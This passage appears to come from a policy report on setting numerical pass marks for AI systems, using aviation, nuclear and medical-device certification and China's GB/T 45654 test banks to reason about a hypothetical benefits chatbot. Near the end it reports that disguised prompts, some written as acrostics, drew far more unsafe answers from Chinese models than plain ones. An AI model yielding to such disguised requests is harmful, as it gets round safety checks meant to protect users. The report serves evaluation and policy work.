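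An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, so 1,000 test flights can't support a prediction that far ahead. Rushby and colleagues argue that the first certificate needs to cover only the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If nothing goes wrong, those flights support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

This is a plausible account of what certifiers do, but it was a proposal for research and lacked its most important number. To estimate that number, Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a certain kind of fault, or counting how many approved systems had run without such a failure. They acknowledged that both methods have weaknesses.

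This explanation is of little help in certifying a language model the same way. The laboratory has already seen the benefits chatbot fail, so p, the probability that it is free of faults, is zero, and only the part of the formula that shrinks remains. At a serious failure rate of 0.4%, the chatbot has about a 2% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations without a serious failure. Good development practice may well lower the failure rate, but the laboratory still has to measure it.

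### Where testing is practical

Many safety systems have less demanding targets. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, the level depends on how often it fails when called upon, or "on demand". Daniels and Tudor reproduce the standard's table of how many demands a system must handle without a failure to support each level:

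| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Systems that run continuously have limits per hour instead, and the strictest of these again requires 3 billion hours at 95% confidence.

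Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency is well suited to testing on demand, because real emergencies may be years apart but testers can simulate one after another. At a minute each, 46,000 simulated emergencies take 32 days. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second. Testing could in theory support even the aviation target in 16 days. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs every second, so its testers can't save time this way.

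Under British guidance from around 1991, the nuclear industry was never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The target for the protection system at the Sizewell B power station was one failure in 10 million demands. Software held to the British limit can meet such a target only if it is backed up by a separate system that fails independently and no more than once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the target for the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, was 100 times stricter still.

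They also rejected the idea that one in 10,000 is the limit of what testing can show. Faster computers and more money allow more simulated tests. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

Daniels and Tudor distrust the approach because it assumes that software is equally likely to fail every time it runs. They describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. A program that can't handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also object that running a million copies for an hour each will never reveal a fault that appears only after two hours of running.

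These are good reasons to test under varied conditions and to say what the test covered, but they don't seem strong enough to rule out statistical testing. Daniels and Tudor accept that its assumptions may hold for a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh is more like the interlock than like the program with the counter, although new benefit rules could affect it much as a leap day affects the faulty calendar.

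The benefits chatbot's pass mark of 1% is well within the range that is practical to test. Grading the answers is harder, because a person has to read them, whereas a simulator can check automatically whether a reactor shut down. At a minute each, 46,000 answers would take one benefits officer about 20 working weeks. If the office worried about a disaster that might happen once in 10 million conversations, it would need 30 million test conversations and would be in much the same position as the aircraft makers.

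### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators and standards bodies have been writing separate rules for machine learning, which are also mainly about process. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an American engineering society, are jointly developing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that was still a draft in 2025. The FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

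Meanwhile, engineers have to work with the existing standards, and even their tools make this difficult. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes work towards running neural networks on a specialised chip in an aircraft. The usual compiler, which translates a network into instructions for the chip, makes so many changes that an inspector would struggle to trace them. The team, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, wrote a new compiler that saves its output after every step. They tried it in simulation on LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits.

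That work addresses whether the chip faithfully runs the network. Traceability does little to solve the separate problem of whether the network gives the right answers.

### A proposal to certify AI by numbers

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that AI regulation should have the kind of numerical limits they see in aviation. They propose two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and defines the range of conditions in which it applies. Then the developer tests the system, which receives a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit.

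The first stage is the better half of the proposal because it makes the authority state publicly how much risk it accepts before anyone knows which products will pass. It also lets an outsider repeat the test against the same limit. A standard for the benefits chatbot could adopt this arrangement without the statistics.

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, which Levy helped to develop. It works on systems that choose between categories, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian":

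1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it, within set limits.
2. For each variation, the tester records the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester applies a formula that may reshape them into one.
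4. The tester calculates how much of the curve lies above the score at which the system would make a mistake.

A companion method, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The method needs few samples because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the tester makes 1,000 variations and none causes a mistake. RoMA can still report a failure probability of one in a billion if the score needed for a mistake lies six standard deviations above the average. But 1,000 samples from a bell curve seldom reach much beyond three standard deviations, so the tester would have checked only the middle of the curve and assumed the shape of the rest. Daniels and Tudor mention an earlier warning from finance, where the same assumption made market crashes look much rarer than they were.

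Levy and Perl cite a validation study that compared RoMA with an exact method on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons each. The exact method took hours, and did not finish within a day on slightly larger networks, while RoMA took less than 16 minutes. The two results differed by less than 1%. That is good agreement for ordinary purposes, but it can't show that RoMA is accurate enough to verify a failure rate of one in a billion, because an error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large as that rate.

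The assumption often fails for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after reshaping. RoMA's estimates were still close in the two cases where the researchers could work out the true figure, at 94.44% against 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. Levy and Perl accept that such results can't support a formal certificate. One of their remedies is to change the range of conditions, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The statistics may then work, but the test would no longer cover the typing errors that claimants make.

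The margin of error that gRoMA adds raises a separate problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the same cautious method that Cybenko and colleagues use. For a margin t and a 1% chance of being misled, the number of samples is

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

With a margin of one in a billion, Hoeffding's bound requires 4.605 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion samples for the same confidence, which would take 77 minutes at that speed, assuming that many independent images with known answers were available. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the sample size for this target in advance, but they don't give the result. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative".

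The example is an emergency braking system for cars, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. It divides the risk between glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often a car would meet it. This resembles an operational profile and is a sensible way to organise a test. However, the example includes no real braking system, images or measured failure rate, so it illustrates the procedure without showing that any system could pass.

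It also mixes units, because the limit is per hour and RoMA's result is per image. Lohn shows that a system classifying ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to make one mistake in 1,000 hours. If a single misread image could cause a braking failure, the limit of one failure in a billion hours would require an error rate a million times lower.

A simpler objection to using the method on a chatbot is that it starts from inputs the system already gets right and measures how often small changes to them make the system fail. If the benefits chatbot gave wrong answers to 2% of ordinary questions, the test would exclude those questions. It would measure the chatbot's stability, but the office would still need to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

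### Proof instead of testing

The remaining option is mathematical proof. Engineers using formal methods specify mathematically what a program should do, and a computer then checks a proof that the program does it. The proof covers every input, including those that would come up once in a million years. Based on Butler and Finelli's result, NASA argued on a web page that engineers who can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion have "no choice" but to use formal methods for life-critical systems.

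In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought there were no problems for which a proof could give practically complete assurance. The tools have improved greatly since then. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in car software. Human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. The tool that used formal methods also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and it took 60% to 80% less time. Tudor's company makes that tool, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

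A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so a proof of the Warsaw software would have confirmed that it followed a bad requirement. Writing the specification can also be the hardest part. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

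Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks, including the ones for avoiding collisions. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a language model has. A proof also requires an exact statement of what the network should do. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance network because it has only a handful of numerical inputs, such as distance and speed, and they can specify the correct output for each range of values. Nobody has written a formula that separates good benefits advice from bad for every question a claimant might type.

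Proofs can help with the ordinary software around a model. The benefits office could use a conventional program to apply the £8,000 savings limit and the exemption for people over 66, and prove that the program does so correctly for every age and amount. The model would ask the questions and explain the result. It might still record £900 when a claimant wrote £9,000, and the program would then apply the rules correctly to the wrong amount. The laboratory could use a few thousand test conversations to measure how often the model makes such errors.

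## Setting the pass mark, with medical devices as the precedent

Someone has to choose the pass mark for the benefits chatbot. A laboratory can test whether the chatbot seriously fails in fewer than 1% of conversations, but not whether 1% is the right limit (all figures for the benefits office are illustrative). Medical regulators have long experience of such choices, because they approve products that they know will sometimes be wrong.

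### Ways to choose the number

A committee can set an absolute rate, as China's rules for chatbots do. Makers then know the target before they start, and it doesn't depend on what else is on the market. But a round number such as 1% may be based on very little evidence, and it goes out of date as products improve.

The committee could instead require the chatbot to do no worse than a human adviser, since most claimants would otherwise ask one. Suppose the office tests its advisers on 3,000 questions and they make 15 serious errors (0.5%), while the chatbot makes 12 on another 3,000 (0.4%). The chatbot's measured rate is lower, but both figures are uncertain, and its true rate could be nearly 0.2 percentage points higher than the advisers'. The committee would therefore still have to choose an absolute number for how much worse than the advisers the chatbot could be.

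It would also have to decide which people to use for the comparison. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites three earlier studies of how well ophthalmologists detect eye disease in people with diabetes. The doctors found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, respectively. A machine could match the doctors in either of the first two studies and still miss about two-thirds of cases.

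Comparing a new product with an approved one avoids the need to measure people's performance. Most new medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market this way, after the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nothing similar exists, the maker can apply for a new category, and later devices can be compared with the first. The FDA applies the same routes to devices that use AI. By autumn 2024 it had authorised nearly 1,000 of these, but none was built on a large language model, so the maker of a medical chatbot had no close predecessor to compare it with. Outside medicine, the AILuminate safety benchmark also grades chatbots partly by comparison with reference models.

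This route is quick and treats competitors alike, but standards can slip. If each new chatbot is allowed to be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last one approved, a failure rate of 0.4% can rise to 1.4% in five generations. A committee can prevent this by always comparing new products with the original, but then the pass mark depends on whatever failure rate the original happened to have.

A committee can also weigh a product's benefit against its harm, starting from what people would get without it. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. Suppose 240 of 1,000 diabetes patients have eye disease. If half of the 1,000 see a specialist who finds 73% of cases, the specialists will find 88. A machine at the family doctor's that examined all 1,000 and found 87% of cases would find 209 and miss 31. It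 would also send about 70 healthy people to a specialist, but it still seems well worth having.

The calculation needs many estimates, and people will disagree about how many needless referrals are worth accepting to find one case. An office could also use it to excuse a poor chatbot by arguing that its telephone queue is worse. Still, this is the only approach that directly estimates whether people will be better off. An absolute rate is much easier to defend if someone has done this calculation first.

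### Glucose meters

People with diabetes use a meter to measure the glucose in a drop of blood, and many set their insulin dose by the reading. ISO 15197, the international standard for these meters, sets an absolute pass mark. Under its 2013 edition, at least 95% of readings must be close to the result of a laboratory method, meaning within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the true level is below 100 mg/dL and within 15% when it is higher. The 2003 edition allowed errors of up to 20% at most levels.

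The standard also covers how serious the errors are. At least 99% of readings must fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by their likely effect on treatment. A reading of 300 when the true level is 250 is wrong by 20%, but the patient needs insulin either way. A reading of 200 when the true level is 60 could lead someone who urgently needs sugar to inject insulin instead.

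For the test, a laboratory takes blood from at least 100 people and measures each sample twice with each of three batches of test strips. Each batch must pass separately, and 190 close readings out of 200 (95%) is enough. Even if the 200 readings were independent, the true share of close readings for a batch with that result could plausibly be as low as 91.7%. The standard therefore allows a batch to pass without strong evidence that its true share is at least 95%.

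### Glucose monitors that control a pump

A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. An "integrated" monitor can send its readings straight to an insulin pump, which may act on them before anyone notices a mistake. The FDA created this category in 2018 when it authorised Dexcom's G6 monitor, and its rule, 21 CFR 862.1355, gives the patient the benefit of the doubt. The maker calculates the share of readings that are close to a laboratory measurement, then the lower 95% confidence bound on that share. The bound itself has to exceed the pass mark:

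| Monitor's reading | Within 15 mg/dL or 15% | Within 40 mg/dL or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% | More than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% | More than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% | More than 99% |

The limits are in mg/dL for the lowest band and in per cent for the other two. Across the whole range, the bound on the share of readings within 20% must also exceed 87%.

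If a maker had 200 independent readings below 70 mg/dL, 179 of them (89.5%) would have to be within 15 mg/dL to meet the 85% mark. With 1,000 readings, about 87% would be enough.

The rule also forbids the errors most likely to lead to the opposite of the right treatment. In the study, the monitor must never read below 70 when the true level is above 180, or above 180 when it is below 70. The benefits standard could include a similar ban, perhaps on telling someone with no money for food that they cannot claim an emergency payment. But how well testing can enforce such a ban depends on the sample size. Finding no such errors in 3,000 independent tests shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

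### The eye-screening trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. IDx-DR is an AI system that uses photographs of a patient's eyes to decide, without a doctor, whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Its makers discussed two targets with the FDA in advance: 85% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 82.5% specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears).

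Abràmoff and colleagues, whose affiliations include the software's maker, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The company froze the software before the trial began. Ordinary practice staff photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images to provide the reference diagnosis.

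The trial produced complete results for 819 people. IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above target. Partly on this evidence, the FDA authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation.

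The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the system's true sensitivity may be below the 85% target. A system with a true sensitivity of 82% would have about a 13% chance of beating 85% in a trial of this size. Under a rule like the one for glucose monitors, IDx-DR would have needed to find 177 of the 198 cases, four more than it did. The trial also had lower limits, and falling below them would have marked the system as inferior. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that it would have stayed above these limits even if all 40 participants without a reference diagnosis had counted against it, which would have cut the sensitivity to 80.7%.

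The result also depends on how non-answers are counted. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge, and ten of those people had the disease. If those ten counted as missed cases, IDx-DR would have found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. Counting them this way would be fair if the practice sends people without a result home, but harsh if it sends them all to a specialist.

An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, about ten percentage points higher than in the trial, which tested the system in ordinary practices. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the laboratory study's better photographs and less demanding reference diagnoses.

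*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) found that the system could give a result for only 63.4% of 875 patients at a German hospital. In the earlier American trial, it gave one for 96.1% of patients with a reference diagnosis. The American staff could retake photographs, and they used drops to widen the pupils of nearly a quarter of patients. The German staff used no drops and could not retake photographs once the system had rejected them. The 96.1% therefore depended on the staff's procedure as well as the software, and a certificate would have to specify both.

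### What a chatbot can borrow

A glucose meter has one task, and a laboratory can check its readings with a better method. Its errors can also be measured as percentages, so a committee can decide that 15% is close enough. When an AI system answers a question about benefits, no instrument can measure the right answer, and telling someone they can claim when they can't is not an error that can be expressed as a percentage.

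Eye screening is closer to the chatbot's situation, because its results are checked against experts' judgement. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded images from the same patients by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one set and 68% by the other. With a target of 85%, the choice of criteria would have decided whether it passed. The answer key could likewise decide whether the benefits chatbot passes, so the committee should settle the rules for writing it before debating the pass mark.

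The chatbot also performs far more tasks than a glucose meter. A committee can set separate marks for some of them, as the FDA does for low, middle and high glucose readings. The benefits standard could have one mark for questions about a single rule and another for questions about a change in circumstances, where a mistake is more likely. A committee could not set a separate mark for every subject a general-purpose chatbot might discuss.

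The benefits office can easily copy several features of the medical tests. It can publish its targets before the test, freeze the software, and apply the pass mark to the confidence bound. It can also have ordinary claimants type the questions, just as ordinary staff took the photographs.

### From a rate to a number of people

The chatbot seriously failed in 0.4% of its test conversations. At that rate, if a million people each ask it one question, about 4,000 of them will get an answer that could make them lose a benefit. At the upper confidence bound of 0.65%, it would be 6,500 people, and a chatbot that only just met the 1% mark would mislead 10,000. At a small office with 5,000 users, the same 0.4% rate would affect 20 people.

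If a committee responded by setting a stricter mark for larger offices, claimants at the small office would face a higher risk simply because fewer people used the service, which is hard to justify. The standard could instead set the same maximum failure rate for every office and add a yearly limit on the expected number of serious failures. The yearly limit would affect only the large offices, which can better afford the extra testing.

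The office should also compare the total with the alternative. If advisers seriously mislead 0.5% of callers, they would mislead 5,000 people in a million calls, more than the chatbot's 4,000. The office would still want to know who those 4,000 are. The chatbot might fail 0.2% of the time for 950,000 users and 4.2% of the time for the other 50,000, perhaps people who receive payments from abroad. The average would still be 0.4%, but this small group would account for 2,100 of the 4,000 people misled.

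The eye-screening studies found differences of this kind. At the German hospital, patients who got a result averaged 46 years old, those whose photographs the system rejected averaged 61, and those whom the staff could not photograph properly averaged 64. Older people often have smaller pupils, and the system gave a result for only 32% of patients whose pupils measured less than 3 mm.

In the American trial, 34 of 265 Black participants (12.8%) had no complete result, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6.1%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the people they could analyse and those they could not, but in a comparison of just these two groups, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. They also found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, although a trial with only 198 cases could easily miss a moderate effect.

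The obvious remedy is to set a separate pass mark for each group. Similarly, the FDA's rule for glucose monitors requires makers to show that the monitor works about as well in children as in adults, or to justify leaving children out. For the chatbot, a random sample of 3,000 questions would include only about 150 from a group that makes up 5% of users. Even if the chatbot answered all of those correctly, testers could conclude only that its failure rate for that group was probably below 2%.

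Separate tests also give a good product more chances to fail through bad luck. Suppose the standard names ten groups, and the laboratory asks 1,049 questions from each and allows five serious failures. A chatbot with a true serious-failure rate of 0.4% in every group would pass each test 75% of the time, but all ten only about 6% of the time. With 3,000 questions per group and 20 failures allowed, it would pass all ten nearly 90% of the time. The laboratory would then have to grade 30,000 answers, so a committee would probably need to limit separate pass marks to the few groups most at risk.

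### Who may choose

Choosing how many misled claimants to accept is a value judgement. Levy and Perl compare it to setting a speed limit. Drivers who obey the limit still have accidents, and the public accepts some accidents in return for being able to travel. Levy and Perl argue that a developer cannot make this choice for an AI system, because engineering and training data cannot show what failure rate is acceptable. They want the public authority that sets the rate to record its reasons, so that the people affected can challenge them.

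The argument is convincing about who should not set the pass mark, but it leaves open how the authority should set it. That step is easy to skip, and Levy and Perl skip it in their own example. They apply aviation's limit to their emergency braking system without asking whether road users would choose the same number or pay what it costs.

In the EU, the choice could fall to JTC 21, the committee that drafts standards for the AI Act. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), is based partly on interviews with the committee's experts. Gornet finds that many value judgements end up in technical standards. Standards bodies tend to avoid the hardest ones by keeping their texts general, so the standards repeat broad ethical principles but give makers no specific instructions. Gornet also finds that large multinational companies are over-represented. They can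 send teams of experts, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part.

A numerical pass mark would force the committee to be specific, but it would also give a more important decision to whoever can afford to attend the meetings. Gornet proposes writing standards for particular uses, which would at least make it clearer whose interests are at stake. A claimants' group, for example, has much more reason to follow the drafting of a standard on benefits advice than one on "trustworthiness" for all AI.

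Other critics want to change who decides or who oversees the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that the EU's system for product standards originally left political decisions to EU institutions. It suggests that the European Commission write "common specifications", official technical rules that can replace harmonised standards, to protect safety and fundamental rights where the standards fall short. It also suggests that a benchmarking institute take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for independent oversight with wider participation. Among the critics, Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

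The European Commission gave the fullest defence of the committees in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It argues that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding, and an association of small businesses leads one of the working groups. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

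These safeguards should catch a standard that is incompetently written or contradicts the law, but they protect less well against a badly chosen pass mark. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. The AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee could defend either 0.5% or 2% as appropriate.

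The survey is also weaker evidence than it seems. Counting experts does not measure their influence, especially if some work in teams and others can barely attend. The Commission has no official figures on who the experts work for, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants who use unpublished information from the process need consent to reveal who else took part or those people's affiliations.

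In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not law, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

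The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had settled only part of this dispute. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in access to approved harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether the public may also see the minutes and lists of participants.

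Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful. She still suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and published the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Open minutes would let a claimants' group see who had argued for a pass mark of 2% instead of 0.5%, and why, but would not give the group a vote.

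Common specifications would let the Commission set a numerical pass mark itself. In February it was not planning any for the AI Act, but it left the option open in case the standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed new rules that would set clearer deadlines for standards and clarify when it may use common specifications as a back-up, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

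The work could also be divided. A committee of experts is well placed to write the test and to calculate the consequences of each possible pass mark, and a minister or parliament could then choose among them. For the benefits chatbot, the committee might publish these options:

| Pass mark for serious failures | People misled per million at the limit | Shortest possible test, with no failures allowed |
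|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 149 questions |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 questions |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 598 questions |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 questions |

Claimants' advisers could dispute the figures before the minister chose. A minister who picked 1% would have to explain in public why misleading 10,000 people in a million was acceptable when adding 299 questions to the test could have halved the limit.

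## What current standards for language systems require

A minister choosing a pass mark for the benefits chatbot might hope to copy one from an existing standard (all figures for the benefits office are illustrative). The main candidates are a Chinese national standard, the AILuminate safety benchmark, the draft ISO standard on evaluating language systems, draft guidance from NIST, Article 15 of the EU AI Act, and EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. To run a conformity test, the office would need test questions, a metric and a pass mark.

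| Document | Test questions | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Topics and minimum numbers; makers write the questions | Share of answers free of 31 listed risks, and refusal rates | Yes |
| AILuminate | Fixed, with the official set hidden | Share of answers that break its rules | Five grades, but no pass or fail |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 (draft) | General requirements for test data | Many, sorted by task | None named in its headings |
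| NIST's draft guidance | Advice on choosing them | Advice on choosing them | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Maker declares its own | "Appropriate" |
| EN 18286 | None | None | None |

Only the Chinese standard has pass marks, and they apply to forbidden content. A chatbot could meet all of them and still give wrong advice about benefits.

### China's three pass marks

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in the output of AI services. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and grossly inaccurate answers from services with higher safety requirements,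 such as medical information services.

At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. That mark is in the body of the standard. An appendix of reference methods explains how to test it and adds two marks for refusals:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
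| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Makers write the questions themselves and update the banks at least once a month. The largest bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other risks. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the bank's 2,000 questions, so the maker chooses the topics of the other 870.

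The third question bank prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question. Such a chatbot would pass the first two tests, because a refusal contains no forbidden content. To pass the third, it has to answer questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. The benefits standard sets a separate limit on non-answers, which has the same effect.

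A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the smaller bank of 500, but it can pass the test on the larger bank of 2,000 by answering the questions safely. News reports have confused the two question banks. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), for example, reports that the model must refuse at least 95% of the 2,000.

The banks and pass marks come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. It used "shall" for the pass marks but "should" for the size of the banks, so a maker could ignore the recommended size and still report that it fully met the requirements. It also called for three samples of 1,000, one checked by people, one by keywords and one by a classification model.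 The new standard merges the last two.

Both documents also set minimum pass rates for training data. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of those must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

GB/T 45654 sets no numerical requirement for accuracy. Makers must use "technical measures" to reduce errors, and the assessor checks their technical documents for such measures, so this part of the standard is a process standard. A wrong answer about the savings limit would hardly fit any of the 31 risks unless the authorities treated benefits advice as a service with higher safety requirements. A chatbot that turned away every eligible claimant could therefore probably pass.

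### What the Chinese samples can show

A model can give 100 bad answers and still pass a 1,000-question test with a 90% pass mark. If the questions were a random sample of all such questions, 100 bad answers would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at 11.7%. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 12% would pass about 3% of the time. The sample is large enough to detect a model that is clearly over the limit. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 10%, a model could give at most 84 bad answers.

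The refusal tests are weaker because they use only 300 questions. A model that wrongly answered 15 of them, or 5%, would just pass, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%. If the upper confidence bound, rather than the measured rate, had to meet the pass mark, a model could wrongly answer at most 8.

A bigger weakness is that the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on each of the fourteen commercial, personal and reliability risks. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on each. A model that gave bad answers to every question on nine of these risks, and to no others, would have about 90 failures and would pass roughly 95% of the time. Those nine risks could include defaming people and leaking their personal details. The benefits standard avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for serious failures.

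The bank consists of questions about dangerous subjects, which most users seldom ask about, so a pass at 90% does not mean that one answer in ten is harmful in ordinary use. Converting the result into a failure rate for real conversations would require an operational profile.

The wording of the questions also affects a model's score. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four Chinese models 538 plainly worded risky questions and statements, along with 8,877 disguised versions, some of them acrostics. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of answers to the plain versions were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for the disguised ones. If the pass mark were 90% safe answers, all four models would pass on the plain versions and fail on the disguised ones. The team based the prompts on its own safety policy, so these results don't predict how the models would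 do on an official question bank. But they show that a maker that writes its own questions has a lot of influence over its score.

Grading errors also distort the measured failure rate. In September 2026 Shanghai launched a public testing platform whose software judges violations with at least 95% accuracy, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), a notice from the city's economy and information technology commission. If this means that the software catches 95% of bad answers and clears 95% of good ones, it would flag 10% of the answers from a model whose true failure rate was 5.6%. The 90% mark would then allow only a little over half the failures it appears to allow.

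### From the test to the filing

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself. Its force comes from a filing requirement. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing. Under TC260-003, makers were already supposed to submit a safety assessment with their application.

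By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that run directly on a filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains the 2024 draft of GB/T 45654. Developers could run the tests themselves or hire an outside agency, and industry insiders said that almost none had hired one. The tests consisted of single questions and answers, so testers didn't have to keep pressing a model after it refused. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with compliance, recommended writing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000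 and showing a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, because provincial regulators often wanted more than the standard required.

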